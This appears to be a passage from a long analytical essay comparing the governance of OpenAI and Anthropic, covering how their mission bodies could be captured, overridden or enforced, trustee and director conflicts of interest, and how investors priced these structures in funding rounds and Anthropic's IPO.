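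At OpenAI the company has more direct influence over selection, because Sam Altman, the chief executive, sits on the nonprofit's board. He also helped negotiate the first replacements after the 2023 crisis. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), an article based on an interview with the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, overstates his role when it says that he selected the current board himself. Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, is still a director, and Paul Christiano joined while saying publicly that OpenAI was not on track to control the risks.

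### What do the members stand to gain?

Anthropic says it designed the trust so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company. A trustee would therefore lose no money by voting for a director likely to slow a profitable launch.

Trustees who own no stock can still be rewarded in other ways. Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee, and by August he had left to become the company's chief global affairs officer. He may have been independent as a trustee, but a trustee who might later take a senior job at the company has a reason not to annoy its executives. A rule against joining the company for two years after leaving the trust would be an easy way to address this.

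Charitable money could also compromise trustees' independence, in a less obvious way. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and that each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The fund may support nonprofits, according to Bilanz. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the flotation, the fund would hold about $75 billion. The trust's chair runs a global health charity, and two of the original trustees also led nonprofits. An independence rule for trustees ought to cover gifts to their organisations as well as shares, though none of this implies that a trustee has gone easy on the company in the hope of a grant.

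OpenAI's directors have more conventional conflicts. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers, as Not For Private Gain points out. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which draws on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit, lists larger interests:

- Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own equity in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California's attorney general.
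- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company from which OpenAI has discussed buying power.
- Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, is chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

A critic might reasonably worry less about directors' ties to OpenAI's customers than about their ties to its suppliers. The head of a financial company gains little from a rise in OpenAI's value and would suffer if an unreliable model got into his company's systems, though he might want early access to new products. A stake in a supplier of chips or power is worth more when OpenAI trains more and larger models, and a mission body may one day have to slow that training. Owning such a stake does not prove that anyone influenced a contract, and a director with a conflict can stand aside. But under the restructuring agreements, the board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's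 independence.

The OpenAI Foundation owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, so a 10% fall in the company's value would cost the Foundation nearly $20 billion that it could have given away. Anthropic's trust has no comparable financial stake. Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that because so many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

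The companies have a good argument for appointing people with connections. Anthropic says the trust's membership reflects AI's effects on global health, international security and society, and its chair wanted trustees who understood competition between governments. People who run banks know how regulators work, and how bad news can fail to reach a board. Executives could easily mislead even a well-intentioned mission body if its members had never run anything or studied AI.

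People who know the industry well tend to have money or friends in it. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by having people without a stake choose experienced executives, such as Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, for the company's board. At OpenAI, mostly the same people supply the business experience and check how the business uses it.

### Is a narrow veto a smaller prize?

Whoever controls the board controls strategy, spending and the choice of chief executive, so founders, investors and rivals all have reason to want that control. A veto over a few named decisions is worth much less to them, because for most of the year nobody gains anything by influencing its holder.

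That changes when a reserved matter comes up. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $500 million a month and the veto holder wants a three-month delay. Winning the holder over is worth up to $1.5 billion to the company. The company knows whose consent it needs and by when, and once it has that consent it may never need to ask again.

A company can influence a mission body more easily by controlling the evidence it sees than by offering a bribe, so it probably won't offer one. The company normally decides which tests to run on the model, how to describe the results and when to send them. If all the evidence that reaches the mission body supports a release, even a stubborn and honest member will vote for it. A board majority has this problem too, but it can order new tests or replace executives who supplied misleading evidence. A veto holder can only keep refusing until it gets better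 evidence.

The right to demand information is only partly helpful. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic may refuse a request from its trustees if the expense or effort would be clearly unreasonable and manifestly greater than the benefit to the trust. But the trustees can't easily judge the benefit of a document they haven't read, and only the company has read it. OpenAI's Foundation has better terms because its own board decides what information it reasonably needs.

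The number of people whom a company must win over also varies. Assuming simple majorities and full attendance, it needs:

- one person, if a single official exercises a golden share;
- three of five members of a committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC);
- three of Anthropic's five trustees to control the trust's appointments, or just one of the trust's four directors to win a particular board vote alongside the founders' three;
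- six of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors, nine of whom already sit on the company's board.

A narrow veto is therefore probably easier to capture at the moment it matters, but capturing it does less damage. A holder who consents to everything leaves the company roughly where it would have been with no mission body. People who capture the right to appoint a whole board can use it to keep out everyone else, including investors who might have removed a bad chief executive.

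### What would it take to remove the power?

A company that cannot influence the members may try to change the rules they work under. The barriers differ a good deal:

| Power | Who must agree to change it | Who outside the company finds out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors | The Foundation's own board | California's attorney general, at least 21 days before the Foundation consents to certain major changes |
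| Anthropic trust's right to elect directors, with the trustees' consent | The trustees and the stockholders | Investors, through stock market disclosures |
| The same right, against the trustees' wishes | A supermajority of stockholders, reportedly 85% under an earlier charter | Investors, through stock market disclosures |
| A veto in a company's charter | The board and the stockholders, with a separate class vote if the change harms the holder's stock | Anyone who reads the charter |
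| A veto in a contract | The company and the holder | Nobody, unless the contract provides for it |
| OpenAI's SSC | The Foundation and OpenAI Group | California's attorney general |
| An ordinary board committee | The board | Nobody, unless disclosure rules apply |

The Foundation's consent would be a strong barrier if the two boards had different members. Since they overlap almost completely, the notice to the attorney general is probably a stronger one. It gives someone with no shares and no seat on either board three weeks to object.

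OpenAI could also ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if it did so should it have trouble going public at a reasonable valuation. Not For Private Gain, which reports that OpenAI may go public in 2027 or sooner, wants the company to confirm that the Foundation's special stock will keep its powers and that the SSC's contractual rights will survive.

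Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's rights without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues describe this as "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders, in case an untried arrangement went wrong. The designers made the required majority grow over time because they expected the company to learn from experience and commitment to matter more as its technology became more powerful.

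Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, objected that nobody could assess this failsafe without knowing the size of the majority it required. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google held most of the votes, they might reach that majority easily. After studying the charter, Stein-Perlman tentatively accepted the threshold as reasonable but still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement. Kingston, a business ethics professor, returned to the discussion in 2026, before the flotation, and answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority of the board.

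Amazon's and Google's shares now normally carry no votes, so there is much less reason to worry about the two companies. The request for the trust agreement was a good one. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports that from November 2024 an earlier version of the rules offered two ways to bypass the trustees. One required 85% of the stockholders' votes, and the other required the support of 75% of the founders' voting stock, among other conditions. In the charter in force in October 2026, loops found no clause that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Bilanz reported on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, that the company had not disclosed the trust's governing terms.

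Fried regards the override, which he calls a kill switch, as the best feature of Anthropic's structure. He expects trustees who fear removal to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans, so they "can't go too far". He may well be right about how trustees would behave, but then investors could restrain the trust without ever holding a vote, and nobody outside would see it happen. Whether that is accountability or capture depends on what the trustees wanted to do. Almost everyone would be glad of the override if the trustees had appointed incompetent directors, but stockholders might object just as strongly to directors who meant to delay a dangerous and very profitable model.

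The flotation has probably changed who can remove the trust. If the 85% rule still applies and covers the votes that stockholders cast on general matters, the other stockholders could not remove the trust without the founders, whose special share carries 50.1% of those votes. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the other votes. The trust would therefore be weakest in a dispute with the founders, two of whom are the company's chief executive and president.

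Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That protection is useful, but the provisions leave directors wide discretion, and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

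### Who can enforce the mission?

OpenAI's mission belongs to a charity, and attorneys general supervise charities. They can act for the public without owning shares or showing personal harm. California and Delaware used this authority to obtain twenty concessions from OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is now investigating the Hugging Face incident.

An attorney general still may not protect the mission reliably. The office oversees thousands of other charities and has few people who can evaluate an AI model. The attorney general is also a politician, who may be reluctant to fight a large local employer or too eager to do so. In May 2026, the campaigners behind the report card wrote to California's attorney general that OpenAI's board lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". They objected to the overlapping boards, which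 his office had accepted as part of the deal.

Anthropic's LTBT is a purpose trust. It exists to achieve a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people, so nobody can sue as a beneficiary. Delaware law lets the trust agreement name others who can enforce it, and Anthropic's agreement names the company and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

Stein-Perlman at first suspected that this was a loophole through which investors could control the trustees. Someone who knew Delaware law replied that such clauses are normal and apply only if the trustees break the rules. This is only partly reassuring, because the designers say the trustees must ensure that the company combines "its pursuit of profit" with its mission. A large stockholder could therefore accuse them of neglecting profit, while somebody harmed by an unsafe model could not accuse them of neglecting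 safety. The trust's enforcers mostly have a financial reason to complain that it is too strict and very little reason to complain that it is too lenient.

Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, tried to enforce its mission through a private suit. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, Gioino reports. A jury's verdict sets no precedent, so another donor might still win on different facts. But few people could afford to try, and those who can are likely to be competitors, as Musk was, which makes their motives easy to attack. The suit was also slow, and the verdict came more than six months after OpenAI completed the restructuring.

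Even so, much of what the public knows about OpenAI's governance came from the case. The testimony and documents revealed the two-thirds rule for dismissing the chief executive, the SSC's two formal delays and the directors' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. The attorneys general had negotiated with OpenAI for months without making any of this public. A private suit can therefore help other enforcers even if the plaintiff loses, as long as it reaches trial.

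### Drift without a takeover

A mission can also weaken without anyone capturing or abolishing the body that protects it. A 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* uses the term "amoral drift" for the danger that commercial pressure will gradually pull an AI company away from its social purpose, even though nobody decides to abandon it.

OpenAI's safety rules may be an example. Its Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outside parties to evaluate models and test safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older document remains in effect, so the company has not withdrawn the promise, but the weaker version is the one that exposes it to legal penalties. The Foundation's powers were the same before and after the newer framework, and none of its six approval rights covers changes to the company's safety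 rules.

OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried doubts that this will matter much, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to focus on safety. He is probably right. Employees are more likely to consult a testing procedure than a mission statement, so changes to the procedure's wording deserve more attention.

However, the drift argument can attribute changes to drift when they have another cause. A company may relax a rule because it has learned that the rule was useless, which looks the same from outside as giving in to commercial pressure. Companies also sometimes resist that pressure. OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation work in August 2026, when Astra approached a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. A mission body would need to see the reasons for each change to tell drift from learning, and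 ideally the old rule would stand until the body agreed to the new one.

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed what would make a commitment to safety last even when it conflicts sharply with profit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a complete answer. Anthropic's trustees are better protected from financial temptation than OpenAI's directors, but stockholders may be able to override them, and no public official is responsible for overseeing them. OpenAI's Foundation is harder to abolish and attorneys general oversee it, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation would be harder to capture if most of its directors came from outside that board and had no stake in OpenAI's suppliers.

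## Which forms will investors accept?

Rules that make a mission body hard to capture also limit what investors can do about that body. Investors can still refuse to buy shares, offer less for them, or make their money conditional on a change of structure. OpenAI's investors set such conditions in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 with its trust in place, and buyers could only accept that structure, at a price they thought fair, or not buy.

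### What investors ask for themselves

Venture capital firms regularly bargain over control, so their contracts show how much of it they will do without. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied 213 investments that 14 of these firms made in 119 American companies between 1986 and 1999. The investors typically had a claim to about half of the company's value, but they controlled a majority of the board seats in only 25% of cases. Founders had a majority in 14%, and neither side did in 61%. Outsiders acceptable to both sides filled many of the remaining seats.

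Investors' control over the board depended on the company's results. Some contracts gave them more seats if the company did badly, which would have raised the share of cases with an investor majority from 25% to 36%. In 95% of the financing rounds, their stock would automatically convert into common stock if the company went public on good enough terms, typically at three or more times the price they had paid. They would then lose their special rights over the board but keep their share of the profits.

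Anthropic's phased majority resembles this pattern, since investors' influence over the board shrank as the company passed its fundraising milestones. But founders who gain control under a venture contract also own stock, whereas the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gains nothing when the company's value rises. Investors who accept a board that nobody controls might still refuse one that a trust or charity controls. The median round in the study was only $4.5 million, so the study is a rough guide to what investors want when they put in billions.

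Investors who lack a board majority usually protect themselves with vetoes, known as protective provisions. A typical set bars the company from selling itself, issuing stock that ranks ahead of theirs or changing its charter to their disadvantage unless holders of a specified share of the preferred stock agree. A mission body's list of reserved matters works the same way, so investors and their lawyers already understand it. They therefore seem more likely to accept a short list of vetoes than a board majority for the mission body.

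That is probably true of a veto over selling the company or changing its mission, which may not come up for years. A veto over releases is different. If a company launches four major models a year and the mission body delays one in ten, investors should expect a delay about every two and a half years, and each could cost a great deal of revenue. Protective provisions mostly concern the company's finances and the investors' own rights, and leave product launches to management.

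Investors also have less protection against a veto holder than against a director. A director the mission body appoints must still consider the stockholders' interests. A foundation deciding whether to consent to a release might have no such duty, and if it owned no stock, it would lose no money by refusing. An investor could reasonably prefer a board majority of experienced executives to a veto held by a few determined activists.

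No leading AI developer has tried to raise money with a mission body that holds only vetoes, so nobody knows which form investors would choose. Nippon Steel accepted a government golden share in US Steel, but only to win approval for its takeover. OpenAI's investors have accepted six vetoes combined with full control over board appointments, after making much of their funding conditional on a restructuring.

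### The conditions on OpenAI's money

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, investors could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. The month before, Reuters had reported that the valuation depended on removing the cap on investors' profits. It also reported that OpenAI was working on a plan to end the nonprofit's control, which would make the company more attractive to investors.

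OpenAI published that plan on 27 December 2024. The commercial company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and would run the business. The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, and spend its money on charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors putting in such sums wanted conventional equity.

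In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead OpenAI's next funding round, an investment of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore stood to lose up to $20 billion, more than in the previous round, if the attorneys general of California and Delaware delayed the restructuring past that deadline.

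OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general. The nonprofit would keep control, but OpenAI would still remove the profit cap. Altman told employees that a cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the field, but no longer made sense with many companies in it. He told reporters that the new plan was good enough for OpenAI to keep raising money.

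He was right about that. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment in December. The following March, OpenAI raised $122 billion while the nonprofit had the right to appoint every director.

| | Structure before October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the nonprofit control the board? | Yes | No | Yes |
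| Are investors' profits capped? | Yes | No | No |
| What investors did | Invested, but made much of the money depend on restructuring | Waited while the attorneys general examined the plan | Paid what they had promised, then invested far more |

### Did investors mind the cap more than the nonprofit?

OpenAI had proposed removing the cap on investors' profits and ending the nonprofit's control. The settlement removed the cap but kept the nonprofit in control, and investors still put in money. That suggests the cap had bothered them more than the nonprofit's control.

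Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into a company that has a 90% chance of failing completely and a 10% chance of returning $50 billion. On average, the investor gets back $5 billion. If a cap limits the return to ten times the investment, the good outcome is worth only $10 billion and the average falls to $1 billion, so the investor breaks even. If there is instead no cap, but a mission body delays products often enough to cut the good outcome by a tenth, to $45 billion, the average return is still $4.5 billion. If the mission body also had a one in five chance of wrecking an otherwise successful company, the average would still be $3.6 billion.

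OpenAI's caps varied, and only the limit of 100 times for its first investors is well known, so a cap may have cost later investors less than this. But a cap always takes away part of the return in the best outcome, and that return is the main reason to make such a risky investment. A mission body reduces returns only if it acts. The venture contracts also suggest that investors accept a loss of control more readily than a cap, because investors in successful companies gave up control and kept their claim on the profits.

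Microsoft also agreed to the settlement, even though its executives had more reason than most to insist on ending the nonprofit board's control. They had learned in November 2023 how suddenly such a board could endanger their investment. The settlement left Microsoft with about 27% of the new company. Microsoft also received other things it wanted, including rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032 and a commitment from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

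However, the investors did not have a free choice between the two changes. The attorneys general would not approve a plan that ended the nonprofit's control, so investors had to accept the compromise or risk getting no restructuring. The control that survived was also weaker than before, and nearly all the nonprofit's directors sit on the company's board. Investors may have accepted the OpenAI Foundation's control because they expected it to have little effect. We would learn more about what investors will accept if most of the Foundation's directors came from outside the company and investors still paid the same price.

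### Would Class N stock survive a flotation?

OpenAI has taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had recently submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. It said it had not decided on the timing and that "it may be a while".

Venture investors' special rights usually end when a company goes public, but nothing in the published terms ends the Foundation's right to appoint directors while it holds its Class N stock. Under these terms, people who bought OpenAI's shares could join a vote to remove a director but could not choose the replacement.

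Investors have accepted worse terms before. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, sold shares with no votes at all when it went public in 2017. But OpenAI's bankers may tell the Foundation that the shares would sell for more if the Foundation gave up some of its power. The Foundation would have a financial reason to agree, since a 5% rise in the share price would add nearly $10 billion to the value of its stake.

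The Foundation's board would have to give California's attorney general advance notice before giving up control. Jesse Fried thinks OpenAI might ask for changes to the agreement if its structure makes it difficult to go public, and he told Fortune (2026) that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". The attorneys general refused to give up nonprofit control when at least $20 billion depended on their decision. It is uncertain whether they or their successors would refuse again if the sum were several times larger.

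### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic did not weaken its trust's formal rights to answer objections like those OpenAI faced, but it did seek new rights for its founders. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked existing shareholders to approve a special class of shares for them. Investors in the IPO would then be buying into a company whose trust elects most of the directors and whose founders control nearly every other vote.

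Anthropic disclosed this. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's governance as "novel" and refers readers to risk factors about it. Lichtenberg quotes a blunter warning from the prospectus, that holders of the public's Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

Investors still wanted the shares. On 17 November, Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of the range. The next day, a day before trading began, it set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million, which brought the sale to $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It would hardly have raised both if its governance had frightened investors.

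The banks that managed the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. The offering had raised $93.5 billion when it closed on 20 November. Of that, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to stockholders who sold some of their shares. SpaceX had set the previous record earlier in the year, with $75 billion, or $86.25 billion including the same kind of option.

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares (unrelated to OpenAI's stock of the same name) to seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA (Anthropic 2026). These purchases are weaker evidence of which governance investors will accept, because the buyers had other reasons to invest. Zinner notes that Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of the shares, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to help finance it. Google bought about $10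 billion, which reduced the financing Anthropic could later request from it by the same amount.

### A controlled company with no controlling owner

Nasdaq calls a listed company "controlled" if one person, group or company holds more than half the votes for its directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors, and it does not have to leave executives' pay and the choice of new directors to them. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust.

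The exemption makes some sense for a company with a dominant owner, who has money at stake and so a reason to watch the managers. Small shareholders may benefit from that supervision, although the owner may also take advantage of them. Anthropic's trust has the voting power of a dominant owner but no money invested. Its trustees may supervise the managers well, but they would not do it to protect the value of anyone's shares. Outside investors therefore lose some of the usual protections without getting a large fellow investor who shares their interest in profit.

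The trust's control may also be weaker than the label suggests. Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control the board's nominating committee, whose consent the trust needs to appoint or remove one of its four directors. Investors who read the prospectus closely may have concluded that the trust could not do much against the founders' wishes. Because the mission majority they accepted had this important qualification, their enthusiasm is weaker evidence of how they would treat an unqualified one.

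### Large investors object, then buy

Pension funds and other large institutions have long opposed unequal voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents many of them, wants those rights to expire within seven years of a company going public. ISS and Glass Lewis, the main firms that advise institutions on how to vote, have for years recommended voting against some directors of newly listed companies whose unequal voting rights have no such limit. Anthropic's arrangement has no fixed end date. It also staggers board terms after the founders' special share disappears, although most large American companies have moved to electing all their directors every year.

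Such advice would have almost no effect at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote all the public shareholders combined. Institutions that dislike the structure can only sell their shares or refuse to buy any.

Many investors cannot easily avoid companies whose governance they dislike. Funds that track a stock market index have to buy the companies in it, whatever their managers think of the governance. S&P Dow Jones stopped adding companies with unequal voting rights to the S&P 500 in 2017 but dropped the rule in 2023. Pension funds may also profit from a company whose voting rules they would normally oppose. Hornstein reported in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public plans stood to gain from Anthropic's rise.

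The record of other technology companies helps explain why opposition to unequal votes has had so little effect. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that weak shareholder votes improve performance, because founders of the most promising companies can demand more control, and investors may simply have accepted bad terms to invest in them.

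Some analysts had expected Anthropic's mission to count against it with investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that its PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. PitchBook (2026), a research firm, scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before the prospectus appeared, and thought the prospectus could move the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. That was the widest range on its scorecard, and most of it lay below the current score. PitchBook was unsure, among other things, whether the founders would have voting control, which they now do.

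Law professors have focused more on whether the structure works than on how it affects the share price. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley told Ortutay that the trust might not be able to remove a majority of the directors if it disagreed with them. He also expected a listed Anthropic to disclose more, because investors would ask questions and the company would want their confidence. If he is right, the listing could help the trustees as well as the shareholders, because managers would find it harder to take back published answers than private ones.

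### Did the trust lower the price?

A trust with the right to elect most of the directors did not prevent a record offering, but we cannot tell from the sale what the shares would have sold for without the trust.

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so a 5% discount would have been roughly $75 billion. The company would have had to issue about 55 million more shares in the IPO to raise the same $91.6 billion. A loss of that size would have mattered to existing owners, but the share price moves too much for anyone to detect it. While the trust's powers stayed the same, the shares rose 17% on their first day, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and fell back almost to $83 the next day before closing at $88.91. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is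 reportedly stagnating* (2026).

Investors also bought shares subject to both the trust and the founders' voting control, so if they paid less than they otherwise would have, either could have been the reason. One may even have raised the price while the other lowered it. An investor who feared that the trustees would hold back profitable models might have welcomed the founders' votes, and one who feared unaccountable founders might have welcomed the trust.

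Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety and tried to make it sound like a normal company. If investors believed that, they had little reason to demand a discount for a mission they did not expect to cost them anything.

Few companies could negotiate from such a strong position. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times that of a year earlier. By Mowshowitz's account it already had $131 billion on hand, so it could have postponed the sale if investors had demanded changes to the trust. The other publicly traded PBCs Ortutay lists, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller, and none has a trust that elects most of its directors.

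Investors might be less patient with a slower-growing company. Danone's chief executive lost his job within nine months of the shareholders' vote for its mission, after investors complained about weak results. The venture contracts in Kaplan and Stromberg's study explicitly tied control to results. Sharma therefore advises Anthropic's investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that test as a listed company.

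OpenAI's IPO could show more clearly how a mission body's control affects what investors will pay. If the Foundation keeps its Class N stock and no founder receives a controlling vote, buyers will have to price the Foundation's control without a founders' majority alongside it.
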